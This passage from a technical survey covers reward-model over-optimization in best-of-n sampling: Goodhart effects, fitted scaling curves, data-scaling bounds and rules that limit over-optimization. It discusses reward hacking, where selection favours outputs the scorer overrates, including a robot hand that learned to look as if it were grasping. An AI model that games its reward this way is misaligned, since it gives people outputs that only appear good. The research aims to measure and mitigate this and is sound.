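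When answers are simply right or wrong, the same effect appears as a race between two groups. Best-of-n succeeds if the highest-scoring correct answer beats the highest-scoring incorrect one. Yano, Ishibashi and Oyamada (2026), in *Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems*, model the scores of the groups as normal, with means $\mu_c$ and $\mu_w$ and standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_w$. At small $n$ the means decide the race, and at large $n$ the spreads do, since the highest score in each group grows roughly as $\mu + \sigma\sqrt{2\log n}$. If correct answers have the higher mean but incorrect ones the wider spread, accuracy rises and later falls towards zero. Setting the two maxima equal gives the approximate turning point:

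$$\log n^\star = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\mu_c - \mu_w}{\sigma_w - \sigma_c}\right)^2$$

With a gap of 1 between the means and standard deviations of 1 for correct answers and 1.5 for incorrect ones, $n^\star$ is about 7. Lowering the standard deviation for incorrect answers to 1.25 raises $n^\star$ to about 3,000. The formula is a leading-order estimate of the $n$ at which incorrect answers catch up, but it agreed well with the best $n$ in Yano and colleagues' simulations.

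They then used six highly ranked reward models to score the 10,000 samples per problem that Brown and colleagues had published, for 2,878 combinations of problem and model. Correct answers had higher average scores, but the scores of incorrect answers often had larger variance, the pattern that leads to a reversal. Accuracy fell as $n$ grew on some sets of problems, while on others it levelled off or kept improving slowly.

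Khalaf and colleagues distinguish four shapes for the curve of true reward against $n$: it may rise throughout, rise and then fall, fall and then rise, or fall throughout. They state as a theorem that the curve turns at most once for any bounded, non-negative true reward, but this is too broad. Suppose that outputs between the 90th and 99.9th percentiles of the proxy score are good, those above the 99.999th are also good, and all others are bad. Best-of-n then returns a good output 95% of the time at $n = 50$, 6% of the time at $n = 5{,}000$ and almost always at $n = 1{,}000{,}000$. The theorem does hold when average quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. A developer who sees a single peak when testing up to some $n$ therefore can't be sure that true reward won't rise again at larger $n$, although that would require an unusual scorer, for which average quality changes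 direction more than once.

### Measuring the curve with a gold scorer

Measuring the curve requires the true reward of many selected outputs, and collecting that many human judgements is too expensive. Gao and colleagues instead used a second reward model, a "gold" scorer with 6 billion parameters, and treated its scores as the true reward. They used it to label 100,000 pairs of outputs, always marking the higher-scoring output as preferred, and trained proxy scorers with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of those labels. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) explains the difference in size by noting that a proxy much smaller than the gold scorer can't fully capture it, just as a real reward model can't fully capture human preferences.

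The prompts were general instructions of the kind people give a chatbot. One was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" These are some of the winning answers when the proxy scorer had 12 million parameters:

| $n$ | Winning answer, in short | Proxy score | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A muddled passage about mussels and clams | −0.19 | −0.52 |
| 10 | A sponge | 0.23 | 0.48 |
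| 100 | A tornado | 0.90 | −0.34 |
| 3,000 | A bore hole | 0.90 | 0.27 |
| 30,000 | A pothole | 0.95 | 0.55 |

The correct answer won at $n = 10$ and then lost to a tornado. Results for one prompt jump about like this, but averages over many prompts follow a smooth curve. With $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the base model, Gao and colleagues found that the average gold score under best-of-n fits

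$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the scorer. The slope is $a - 2bd$, so the curve peaks at

$$d^\star = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R(d^\star) = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

and returns to zero at $d = a/b$, where the KL divergence is four times its value at the peak. (A caption in the paper gives $a/2b$ as the maximum score, but that is the distance at which the maximum occurs.)

With illustrative values of $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gain peaks at 1 when $d = 2$, or 4 nats, which takes about 147 samples. Six samples give three quarters of the peak gain. Halving or doubling the 147 samples would lose less than 1% of the peak gain, and the gain would fall back to zero at about 24 million samples.

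The two coefficients correspond roughly to two kinds of error. If the scorer's errors are independent normal noise, the true gain grows almost in proportion to $d$, but more slowly than the proxy gain. Gao and colleagues therefore attribute the amount by which $a$ falls below the slope of the proxy score to regressional Goodhart. They attribute the bending term $b$ mostly to extremal Goodhart, since independent normal noise can't make the true score decline. This explanation is plausible, but they did not test it by examining the outputs that scored too high.

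They chose the formula by trying different forms on data up to $n = 1{,}000$, about 6 nats. It then predicted the result of a later test with up to 60,000 samples per prompt, about 10 nats. The formula has no derivation, but the later test is evidence for it beyond the data used to choose it. They found no satisfactory formula for the proxy score itself.

Larger scorers gave higher gold scores. Both coefficients changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of the number of parameters. Because $b$ fell as scorers grew, larger scorers allowed more selection before the gold score dropped. Stiennon and colleagues had seen a similarly gradual effect on accuracy with human labels, where doubling the size of the reward model added about 1.8 percentage points and doubling the data added about 1.1.

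More training data also helped, but only above a threshold of about 2,000 comparisons. Below it, scorers of every size were hardly better than chance. Training on the same 2,000 comparisons four times did not improve the gold score, while training on 8,000 different comparisons did much better. Larger scorers did not seem to need much less data than smaller ones to pass the threshold, though Gao and colleagues caution that this result contradicts some of their other internal findings and may be peculiar to their set-up. They also found weak evidence that two scorers with the same loss on held-out comparisons hold up equally well under selection, regardless of their size and amount of training data.

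The size of the base model mattered less than the researchers had expected. A model with 6 billion parameters started from a higher gold score than one with 1.2 billion and gained less from selection. But their gold scores peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for both models. The comparison covered only two sizes, but if the result holds more widely, a developer who moves to a larger base model can keep the same $n$.

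### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

Gao and colleagues also used the proxy scorers to fine-tune the base model by reinforcement learning. The gold score then followed a different formula:

$$R(d) = d\,(a' - b' \log d)$$

This curve peaks where $\log d = a'/b' - 1$. It bends more gently than the best-of-n curve, and reinforcement learning needed far more KL divergence both to reach its peak and to go past it. This is because best-of-n picks among outputs the base model already produces, while each step of reinforcement learning starts from the result of the step before. The divergence of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of $n$, and that of reinforcement learning grew roughly with the square of the number of steps.

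Gao and colleagues conclude that KL divergence can compare runs of one method but shouldn't be used to compare best-of-n with reinforcement learning. Some changes to a model, such as certain shifts in wording, raise the divergence without affecting either score. Comparing the two methods at the same divergence therefore doesn't show which is safer.

The methods looked much more alike when measured against the proxy score instead. Reinforcement learning at first needed a larger rise in proxy score than best-of-n to reach the same gold score, but its gold score peaked higher. Penalizing KL divergence during training, the usual safeguard, had the same effect on the gold score as stopping early, though Gao and colleagues warn that this result may be sensitive to the training settings.

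The rise and fall also occurs in methods without a separate scorer. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues, 2024) found it in methods that train a language model directly on preference pairs. The paper used GPT-4's verdicts in place of a gold score. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking* (2026) reports it outside text, in models that control robots.

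### How the peak grows with training data

Gao and colleagues could not find a clean rule for how their coefficients depend on the amount of training data. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes that the peak gain grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer.

They derive it from a simple model. There is a large universe of possible responses, whose true rewards are independent and normal with standard deviation $\sigma$. Each response is a candidate for a given prompt with probability $p$. Someone has compared $M$ pairs of responses, chosen without knowledge of their rewards. A selection rule may use these results in any way it likes, as long as its KL divergence from the base model stays within a budget $K$. Its expected gain $\Delta$ then satisfies

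$$\Delta \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

The proof treats the two limits separately. For the budget, a standard inequality relates the average of a quantity under one distribution to its average under another and the divergence between them. For any positive number $t$ it gives

$$\Delta \le \frac{K}{t} + \frac{t\sigma^2}{2}$$

The right-hand side is smallest at $t = \sqrt{2K}/\sigma$, where it equals $\sigma\sqrt{2K}$. A rule that stays close to the base model can't concentrate on rare, excellent responses, however accurate its scores are.

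The limit from data arises because $M$ comparisons involve at most $2M$ different responses, of which on average at most $2pM$ are candidates for the prompt. The comparisons provide no information about any other response, so choosing one of those has an expected gain of zero. At best, then, the rule picks the highest of about $2pM$ normal draws, whose expected maximum is at most $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(1 + 2pM)}$.

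Aouad and colleagues also show that a rule can come close to the bound. The rule takes about $\sqrt{2M}$ responses and compares every pair. This uses no more than $M$ comparisons and gives the complete ranking, so the rule can return the best candidate. When the budget is large enough, the gain is close to $\sigma\sqrt{2\log(p\sqrt{2M})}$. For large $M$, the logarithm is about half the one in the upper bound, so the gain is below the bound by a factor of at most about $\sqrt{2}$.

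The weakest assumption is that a comparison gives no information about responses outside the pair. The purpose of a reward model is to generalize to outputs that nobody has compared, and the theory represents this only through $p$, which Aouad and colleagues describe as a stylized measure of overlap between prompts. The bound also concerns the best achievable gain and doesn't explain why the true reward falls beyond the peak. Experiments are therefore needed to determine whether the growth rate applies to real scorers.

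Aouad and colleagues used a gold scorer with 70 billion parameters to judge responses from Qwen3-4B-Instruct, a 4-billion-parameter chat model. They sampled 600 responses to each of 1,000 prompts from a public collection of chatbot conversations. Pairing these responses gave 300,000 comparisons, and they trained proxy scorers with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of them. They then drew 8,192 responses to each of 128 new prompts, ran best-of-$n$ at many values of $n$ up to 8,192 and recorded the highest average gold score that each proxy reached.

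They fitted curves of the form $a + b f(M)$ to these peaks, with four choices of $f$. An $R^2$ of 1 means a perfect fit.

| Scorer | Labels | Selection | $\sqrt{\log M}$ | $\log M$ | $\sqrt{M}$ | $M$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Exact | Best-of-n | 0.992 | 0.990 | 0.803 | 0.571 |
| 0.6B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.951 | 0.954 | 0.775 | 0.537 |
| 1.7B | Noisy | Best-of-n | 0.963 | 0.957 | 0.743 | 0.511 |
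| 4B | Exact | Tilting | 0.970 | 0.963 | 0.721 | 0.476 |

Tilting weights each response by the exponential of its proxy score, which approximates the ideal result of reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. With exact labels and best-of-n, $\sqrt{\log M}$ gave an $R^2$ of 0.989 for the 1.7B scorer and 0.972 for the 4B one.

These results clearly rule out growth in proportion to $M$ or $\sqrt{M}$. The evidence for $\sqrt{\log M}$ over $\log M$ is weaker, because the two curves look much alike over this range. A statistical test could not distinguish them for the 0.6B scorer, but favored $\sqrt{\log M}$ for the two larger scorers with exact labels. Either way, the returns diminish steeply. If the gain were exactly proportional to $\sqrt{\log M}$, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 would raise it by 40%, and doubling the data again would add less than 3%. Real gains can grow faster than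 that because the starting level is a free parameter in the fitted curves.

The design also varies the number of prompts and the number of comparisons together. Each prompt contributes 300 comparisons, so the smallest scorers learned from two prompts and the largest from 1,000. The curve therefore shows only their combined effect.

To imitate human inconsistency, Aouad and colleagues repeated the training with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry formula, which reversed 33.6% of the 300,000 labels. Their theory predicts that the peak still grows as $\sqrt{\log M}$, with a smaller guaranteed gain when the noise is greater. The $\sqrt{\log M}$ curve still fit well, although $\log M$ fit slightly better for the 0.6B scorer. They suspect that more data is needed to average out the noise before the predicted growth shows clearly. The theory also assumes that true rewards are normally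 distributed. For the four prompts they examined, the gold scores had a longer tail of bad responses than of good ones, so the fit does not seem to depend on exact normality.

### Choosing n

The theory suggests a KL budget of about $\log(pM)$, where $M$ is the number of comparisons used to train the scorer. With a smaller budget, the rule wastes information in the comparisons, and with a larger one it starts to select on errors. Best-of-n has a divergence of about $\log n - 1$, so this budget makes $n$ roughly proportional to $M$. However, the construction that comes close to the bound needs a budget of only $\log(p\sqrt{2M})$, which would make $n$ proportional to $\sqrt{M}$. The value of $p$ is also unknown for real scorers, so the theory is more useful for showing how $n$ should change than for setting its exact value. A scorer trained on more comparisons can be used with more samples,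 and a value of $n$ tuned for one scorer may be wrong for its replacement.

Choosing $n$ requires judging the top-scoring outputs at each value by something other than the proxy score. A rough estimate is enough because the curve in Gao and colleagues' formula is flat near its peak, and choosing the smaller of two similar values saves compute. Using a single $n$ for all prompts is still a compromise, because Yano and colleagues' turning point depends on how the scores of right and wrong answers are spread for each problem and can differ by orders of magnitude between problems.

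### What a gold scorer can't show about human judgement

Most of the measurements above use a reward model in place of human raters. *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization* (2025) notes that nearly all studies of over-optimization do this, because human ratings are expensive and people find it hard to give an answer a single score.

A gold scorer also makes mistakes. In the riddle about holes and water, it gave 0.55 to the wrong answer selected at $n = 30{,}000$ (the pothole) and 0.48 to the right answer selected at $n = 10$ (the sponge). Gao and colleagues also warn that reward models may be substantially correlated with one another. If the proxy and the gold scorer share a fault, such as a bias toward long answers, selection that exploits it raises both scores. The experiment then shows an improvement where a person would see a decline, and the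 gold score peaks at a larger $n$ than actual quality does.

People also make systematic mistakes, which random noise in the labels doesn't reproduce. Gao and colleagues point to labelers who choose an output that only appears to do what they want, as when a simulated robot hand learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A scorer trained on such labels learns to reward the appearance. More labels of the same kind would not correct this, and having the same people judge the outputs the scorer selects would not reveal it.

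Direct evidence from people is more limited, but it agrees on the main point. Stiennon and colleagues' labelers liked summaries less once fine-tuning had pushed the reward model's score too far. For best-of-n, Nakano and colleagues checked their predictions against human preference only up to 64 samples. Aouad and colleagues leave testing their growth rate on human preferences to future work.

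## Selection rules that limit over-optimization

In best-of-n, drawing more samples makes the candidates more likely to include a good output, but it also makes selection stricter, so errors in the scorer do more damage. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) attribute the method's weakness to this dual effect. Some newer rules control strictness with a separate setting, so a developer can draw more samples without making selection stricter. Others correct the scores before selection.

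### Soft best-of-n

Soft best-of-n draws and scores $n$ outputs as usual, then picks one at random with probabilities that favor high scores:

$$P(\text{return } y_i) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_i)/T}}{\sum_{j=1}^n e^{r(x,y_j)/T}}$$

The setting $T$ is a temperature, separate from the one used to sample text. Near zero, the rule becomes ordinary best-of-n, and at very high values it ignores the scores. For the four answers about the wine stain, the probabilities are:

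| $T$ | B (score 2.0) | D (1.0) | A (0.5) | C (−0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 2% | 0.2% | under 0.1% |
| 1 | 60% | 22% | 13% | 5% |
| 4 | 33% | 26% | 23% | 18% |

If $T$ stays fixed while $n$ grows, the returned outputs approach a fixed target, the tilted distribution, which multiplies each output's base probability by $e^{r/T}$ and has the highest average score for its KL divergence. Best-of-$n$ has no such fixed target. *Sample, Don't Search* (Faria and Smith, 2025) shows that when scores are roughly normal, best-of-$n$ resembles a tilted distribution whose temperature falls as $n$ grows. For scores with a standard deviation of 1, the paper's formula gives a temperature of about 0.62 for best-of-16 and 0.32 for best-of-1,000.

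A low temperature needs many samples. For scores between 0 and 1, *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* proves that the KL divergence between the target and the actual outputs is at most

$$\frac{1}{n}\sinh^2\left(\frac{1}{2T}\right)$$

At $T = 0.5$, 139 samples are enough to guarantee a divergence from the target distribution below 0.01 nats, but the same guarantee requires about 550,000 at $T = 0.1$. The guarantee concerns only the proxy reward. If the scorer overrates bad outputs, the target distribution gives them too much probability, and drawing more samples brings the results closer to that distribution. Choosing the temperature therefore requires checking the true reward.

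### HedgeTune and Best-of-Poisson

Khalaf and colleagues propose HedgeTune, a procedure for making that choice. It needs a calibration set of outputs with both proxy and true scores. The true scores can come from a stronger judge that is too expensive to run on every request. HedgeTune converts the proxy scores to percentiles and finds the setting at which the expected true reward stops rising.

For best-of-n, the expected true reward is the integral of $g(u)\,nu^{n-1}$, where $g(u)$ is the average true reward at percentile $u$. Setting its derivative with respect to $n$ to zero gives

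$$\int_0^1 g(u)\,(1 + n\ln u)\,u^{n-1}\,du = 0$$

The factor $1 + n \ln u$ is negative when the proxy percentile $u$ is below $e^{-1/n}$ and positive when it is above. At $n = 16$, this boundary is the 94th percentile. A small increase in $n$ therefore moves probability from outputs below the boundary to outputs above it, which helps only if the outputs that gain probability are better on average than those that lose it. For soft best-of-n, the best temperature is the one at which proxy percentile and true reward are no longer positively correlated among the outputs likely to be selected.

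The search relies on the single-peak theorem, which doesn't hold for every scorer. If the curve has several turning points, a point with zero slope may be a low point or a lesser peak. Plotting the whole curve from the calibration set is a simple safeguard.

Khalaf and colleagues also introduce Best-of-Poisson, which runs best-of-n with a random number of samples. The program draws a number from a Poisson distribution with mean $\mu$, adds one so that there is always a candidate, and returns the highest-scoring output. Averaging the best-of-n density over the possible sample counts gives the winner's percentile the density

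$$(\mu u + 1)\,e^{\mu(u-1)}$$

Under Best-of-Poisson, the density of the selected output's score percentile $u$ is close to an exponential in $u$, the shape of a tilted distribution when scores are uniform. Its KL divergence from the base model is at most 0.007 nats above the minimum possible for the same average percentile. Its advantage is that one parameter, $\mu$, covers the whole range from the base model to strict selection. Best-of-Poisson still over-optimizes if $\mu$ is too large.

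To test these rules, Khalaf and colleagues generated 60,000 responses to one summarization prompt and built a proxy reward that matched the true reward except at the top, where they reversed its relation to quality. With the top 5% mis-scored, soft best-of-n at the best temperature gave about 10% more true reward than best-of-n from around 50 samples onwards. In a second test, they trained small scorers on labels from a larger gold scorer. Soft best-of-n with a well-chosen temperature reached the peak true reward and avoided the later decline. When a scorer's ratings conflicted with the gold scorer's throughout, ignoring that scorer worked best.

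Soft selection is therefore most useful when $n$ is already too large for the scorer. A developer who can choose $n$ can often get a similar result with fewer samples by using ordinary best-of-n at the $n$ where its performance peaks.

### Ensembles of scorers

An ensemble scores each output with several reward models and uses their disagreement as a warning. Coste and colleagues, in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways of combining $k$ scores. One takes the mean, another takes the lowest score, and the third subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

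$$\frac{1}{k}\sum_i r_i - \lambda\,\mathrm{Var}(r_1, \dots, r_k)$$

Suppose five scorers give one answer 1.0, 1.1, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.0, and another answer 0.6, 0.7, 0.5, 0.6 and 4.0. The fifth scorer probably has a fault that inflates its score for the second answer.

| Combined score | First answer | Second answer |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 1.28 |
| Lowest | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| Mean minus half the variance | 1.00 | 0.35 |

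The mean selects the second answer because one very high score outweighs the other four. The other two methods select the first.

Coste and colleagues trained five scorers with 44 million parameters each and used a 7-billion-parameter gold scorer as the true reward. With $n$ up to 12,500 samples per prompt, selecting by the mean score, the lowest score or the variance-penalized score gave a true reward about 30% above the average result of a single scorer. The gain was about 75% when the researchers reversed a quarter of the training labels to imitate human disagreement. With these noisy labels, the true reward declined at large $n$ under the mean, but it did not decline under the other two methods. Ensembles also helped with larger scorers and with more training data.

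The five scorers were trained on the same data and differed only in their random seeds, which set the starting weights of the scoring layer and the order of the examples. If training on that data leads all five to favor long answers, they will give a bad long answer similarly high scores, and the penalty for disagreement will be small. The experiment with randomly reversed labels doesn't test for such shared faults.

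The other drawback is that five scorers need five passes for every candidate. Even ensembles built from small add-on weights use extra memory and computation, as *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024) points out. This is a reason to look for an uncertainty estimate that needs only one scorer.

### Caution with a single scorer

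Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, get such an estimate from the scorer's internal state. They train a second, smaller network, the predictor, to reproduce that state for ordinary outputs of the base model. On an unusual output the predictor tends to make a larger error, and the size of the error becomes a penalty:

$$r_{\text{cautious}}(x,y) = r(x,y) - \lambda\,\lVert P(x,y) - h(x,y)\rVert^2$$

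Here $h$ is the scorer's state at a chosen layer and $P$ is the prediction. Training needs prompts and sampled outputs but no quality labels. At inference time, the penalty takes about as much compute as the score. The method reverses curiosity, a reinforcement learning technique that rewards an agent for visiting situations a predictor gets wrong.

Yu and colleagues tested it with Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and an older open scorer, OASST. They trained the predictor only on problems from GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, but also tested it on the harder MATH-500 and the mostly non-mathematical BIG-Bench Hard. Each cell gives the best accuracy at any $n$, then the accuracy at $n = 512$, in percent.

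| Test | Scorer alone | Penalty alone | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3, then 71.5 | 81.3, then 80.3 | 82.6, then 81.1 |
| MATH-500 | 11.5, then 8.5 | 13.6, then 11.9 | 12.3, then 10.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3, then 1.7 | 22.9, then 22.1 | 18.5, then 11.0 |

On GSM8K, the combination beat the scorer's best result by 3.3 points and its result at $n = 512$ by 9.6 points. On the two harder sets, choosing the most ordinary output worked better than using the scorer at all. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the scorer giving higher scores to answers that look like careful work.

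Yu and colleagues give an example in which a scorer ranked 1,000 candidate solutions to a problem about three people's laundry. It put a long step-by-step solution first, although that solution halved the wrong person's laundry in one step and didn't give its answer in the required format. With a penalty for unusual outputs, the solution fell to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the missing format made it look unusual. Some of the measured improvement may therefore come from better formatting rather than better reasoning. The penalty also can't distinguish a rare mistake from a rare excellent answer, because it measures only how unusual an output is.

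The weight of the penalty did not need fine adjustment. On a scale from 0 (scorer alone) to 1 (penalty alone), weights of 0.6 and 0.8 gave 80.2% and 81.0% accuracy on GSM8K at $n = 512$, compared with 71.2% at 0. When the predictor instead learned to imitate a random network, accuracy never exceeded 74.9%, so the scorer's learned features matter. A larger predictor roughly halved the prediction error but gave lower accuracy, probably because it predicted unusual outputs well too.

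### Markov chain sampling

QAlign, Faria and Smith's method, aims for the same tilted distribution as soft best-of-n but gets there by repeatedly revising one output:

1. Sample an output $y$ from the base model.
2. Choose a random position in $y$, keep the text before it, and let the base model write a new ending. Call the result $y'$.
3. Replace $y$ with $y'$ with the probability below, and otherwise keep $y$.
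4. Repeat from step 2.

$$\min\left\{1,\ \exp\left(\frac{r(x,y') - r(x,y)}{T}\right)\frac{|y|}{|y'|}\right\}$$

A revision always replaces the current output if it scores higher and isn't longer. At $T = 0.5$, a revision of the same length that scores 0.5 lower replaces the current output 37% of the time, so the chain can move away from a high-scoring output. The acceptance rule includes the ratio of lengths because a longer text has more positions where it can be cut. This is a case of the Metropolis-Hastings algorithm, and over many steps the outputs in the chain follow the tilted distribution. The method works with any model that can continue a given text, even if its token probabilities are hidden.

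For questions with a definite answer, QAlign takes a majority vote over its chain of sampled outputs rather than returning the highest-scoring one. For open-ended text, it returns the output whose wording overlaps most with the others.

Faria and Smith tested QAlign on an 8-billion-parameter Tülu 3 model with a general-purpose scorer. With 1,024 samples, QAlign averaged 67.1% across five tests of mathematics, knowledge, truthfulness and instruction following, and best-of-n averaged 53.5%. A majority vote that ignored the scorer reached 62.3%, so voting alone could account for 8.8 points of QAlign's 13.6-point lead over best-of-n. Best-of-n was also past its peak at this sample size. With a scorer trained specifically for GSM8K, best-of-n outperformed QAlign at first but then declined. On GSM-Symbolic, which changes the numbers in GSM8K problems and adds irrelevant details, QAlign only matched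 the majority vote.

Each revision depends on the one before, so a single chain can't generate its samples in parallel as best-of-n can. However, a revision rewrites only about half of the text on average.

### The case against best-of-n

It is disputed whether best-of-n is worse than such rules once $n$ is well chosen, because the main paper on each side measures something different.

Huang and colleagues measure the scorer's error by $\varepsilon^2$, the average squared difference between proxy and true reward on the base model's outputs. They measure success by expected true reward, compared with a better hypothetical model $\pi^\star$. The shortfall from that model is the regret. They define coverage relative to the same model:

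$$C = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi^\star}\left[\frac{\pi^\star(y \mid x)}{\pi_0(y \mid x)}\right]$$

A large $C$ means poor coverage. If the base model gives good outputs 5% of the time, and $\pi^\star$ gives only those outputs in the same proportions, $C$ is 20. Huang and colleagues prove that for every selection rule there is a case with the same scorer error and coverage in which the regret is at least

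$$\frac{1}{4}\sqrt{C\,\varepsilon^2}$$

With $C = 20$ and $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is 0.056 on a reward scale from 0 to 1. No amount of sampling removes it, because the scores are not informative enough.

For best-of-n, they prove that the regret is at most of the order of

$$\frac{C}{n} + \sqrt{n\,\varepsilon^2}$$

apart from constants and logarithms. The first term falls as more samples make a good candidate likelier. The second grows because stricter selection can concentrate on the scorer's errors. Suppose $\varepsilon$ is 0.01 and all of the error lies in 1% of outputs, each overrated by 0.1. If these outputs score highest, best-of-100 returns one 63% of the time and can lose about 0.1 each time. A single random sample would almost never run into the fault.

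Balancing the two terms gives best-of-n a regret proportional to $\varepsilon^{2/3}$, while the best possible rule achieves regret proportional to $\varepsilon$. When $\varepsilon = 0.001$, $\varepsilon^{2/3}$ is 0.01, ten times larger. Huang and colleagues also construct cases in which best-of-n has regret at least this large, up to a constant factor, at every $n$, so a tighter proof could not close the gap.

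Their alternative, InferenceTimePessimism, gives each output a weight that grows linearly with its score above a cutoff $c$:

$$w(y) = \max\left\{0,\ \frac{r(x,y) - c}{\beta}\right\}$$

The program chooses $c$ so that the weights of the candidates average 1. Suppose four candidates score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.4, and $\beta$ is 0.1. The cutoff $c$ is then 0.6, and the weights are 3, 1, 0 and 0. If the maximum possible score is 1, no weight can exceed $(1 - 0.6)/0.1 = 4$. The program considers the candidates in turn and accepts each with probability equal to its weight divided by 4. This probability is 75% for the first candidate and 25% for the second. The program returns the first candidate it accepts, or a fresh sample if it accepts none. A larger $\beta$ lowers the cutoff and spreads the choice over more candidates.

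The weights have a limit that does not depend on the number of samples, which limits the influence of errors in the scorer. With the ideal $\beta$, the regret matches the lower bound up to a constant. For any fixed $\beta$, quality is guaranteed to stay above a certain level however many samples the program draws.

Huang and colleagues compared the rules on GSM8K with 8,192 samples per problem. The table gives the percentage change in accuracy relative to a single sample, first for InferenceTimePessimism and then for best-of-n.

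| Base model | OASST scorer | Gemma scorer | Llama scorer | ArmoRM scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-Mini | 0.9 / −5.6 | 5.6 / 4.1 | 12.0 / 12.1 | 12.4 / 13.1 |
| Phi-3-Small | 0.3 / −3.1 | 1.3 / 1.2 | 5.4 / 5.7 | 4.8 / 5.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.2 / −12.1 | 25.4 / 22.5 | 57.3 / 58.3 | 53.2 / 63.7 |
| Llama 3 3B | 5.2 / −4.4 | 14.4 / 11.5 | 27.5 / 27.4 | 29.7 / 30.5 |

With the weak OASST scorer, InferenceTimePessimism prevented a loss for all four models. With the two strongest scorers, it usually tied with best-of-n or did worse, by as much as 10 points for Mistral. The comparison favored InferenceTimePessimism, since the researchers used its best $\beta$ but kept best-of-n at 8,192 samples. They acknowledge that the two perform similarly when $n$ is well chosen. They attribute this to GSM8K answers being either right or wrong, a case in which their theory predicts that best-of-n is close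 to optimal.

### The case for best-of-n

Sriraman and Block argue in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* that expected reward is often the wrong measure of success. Developers usually learn about quality from comparisons, so the paper instead uses the win rate against a random sample from the base model. It measures the scorer's error by $\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}$, the share of random pairs that the scorer puts in the wrong order. A pair counts as half an error if it is tied in either the scorer's ranking or the true ranking, but not both.

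Up to a constant, the regret of best-of-n in win rate is then at most

$$n\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}\log\frac{1}{\varepsilon_{\text{pw}}} + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi_0), \qquad M = \frac{n}{\log(1/\varepsilon_{\text{pw}})}$$

The first term accounts for over-optimization. Best-of-n can make an output at most $n$ times as likely, so misordered pairs can matter up to $n$ times as much as they do in random samples. The second term accounts for having too few samples. It measures how much the probability under the better model, $\pi^\star$, exceeds $M$ times the probability under the base model. If $\pi^\star$ gives half its probability to an output that the base model produces 1% of the time, the excess is $0.5 - 20 \times 0.01 = 0.3$ at $M = 20$ and zero at $M = 50$.

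Sriraman and Block also prove that for any selection rule there are cases with a regret of at least the order of

$$\min_M\left\{M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \mathcal{E}_M(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi_0)\right\}$$

Best-of-n with the right $n$ matches this up to a logarithmic factor. The lower bound assumes that no single output has a noticeable probability, which is reasonable for long answers.

The two results are compatible because they use different measures of error. In Huang and colleagues' proof, best-of-n fails in cases where rare outputs have a large effect on average reward. A win rate counts a disastrous answer as one loss, the same as an answer slightly worse than its rival. A system that wins 99% of comparisons but gives dangerous advice in the other 1% may therefore have a poor expected reward. Sriraman and Block also show that a small pairwise error can't guarantee a small loss in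 expected reward.

The two measures of scorer error can also give opposite results. A scorer can rank every output correctly even when its squared error is large, and when many outputs are nearly equal in quality, tiny errors can scramble their order while the squared error stays close to zero. When answers are either right or wrong, win rate and expected reward rise and fall together, and both papers find well-tuned best-of-n close to optimal. Results on tests such as GSM8K therefore don't show whether win rate or expected reward is the better measure for open-ended writing or advice.

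### Returning one of the top candidates

Sriraman and Block agree that best-of-n gets worse when $n$ is too large. To address this, they draw $N$ outputs, keep the $N/M$ (rounded up) with the highest scores, and return one of those at random. With $N = 64$ and $M = 8$, they keep the eight highest-scoring outputs, and each has a one-in-eight chance of being returned.

The number $M$ now controls how strict the selection is. Drawing 640 samples instead of 64 increases the number kept from 8 to 80, so the rule still chooses from the top eighth. An output can become at most 8 times as likely as under the base model, compared with 64 times for best-of-64.

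In the earlier example, the scorer is perfect except that it overrates one output in 1,000, and these overrated outputs always score highest.

| $N$ | Best-of-$N$ returns a faulty output | Random choice from the top eighth returns one | Proxy win rate of the second rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 6.2% | 0.8% | 93.1% |
| 640 | 47.3% | 0.8% | 93.7% |
| 6,400 | 99.8% | 0.8% | 93.7% |

More samples bring in more faulty outputs, but the group from which the program chooses grows at the same rate. The extra samples only make the estimate of where the top eighth begins more precise. In the bound on regret, the number of samples accordingly appears only in a term of order $1/N$, which shrinks as $N$ grows:

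$$\mathcal{E}_M(\pi^\star \,\|\, \pi_0) + M\,\varepsilon_{\text{pw}} + \frac{1}{N}$$

If the outputs compete against a different model rather than the base model, the last term shrinks more slowly, in proportion to $\sqrt{M/N}$.

This protection lowers the true reward when $M$ is too small. In the same example, $M = 8$ gives an expected true reward of about 1.6, compared with 2.14 for best-of-64. With very many samples, $M = 100$ would give about 2.3, slightly more than best-of-n at its peak. At $M = 1{,}000$, the top group would contain only faulty outputs, with a true reward of −1. Sriraman and Block expect best-of-n to remain the usual choice where a developer does not need to keep performance from falling as $N$ grows.

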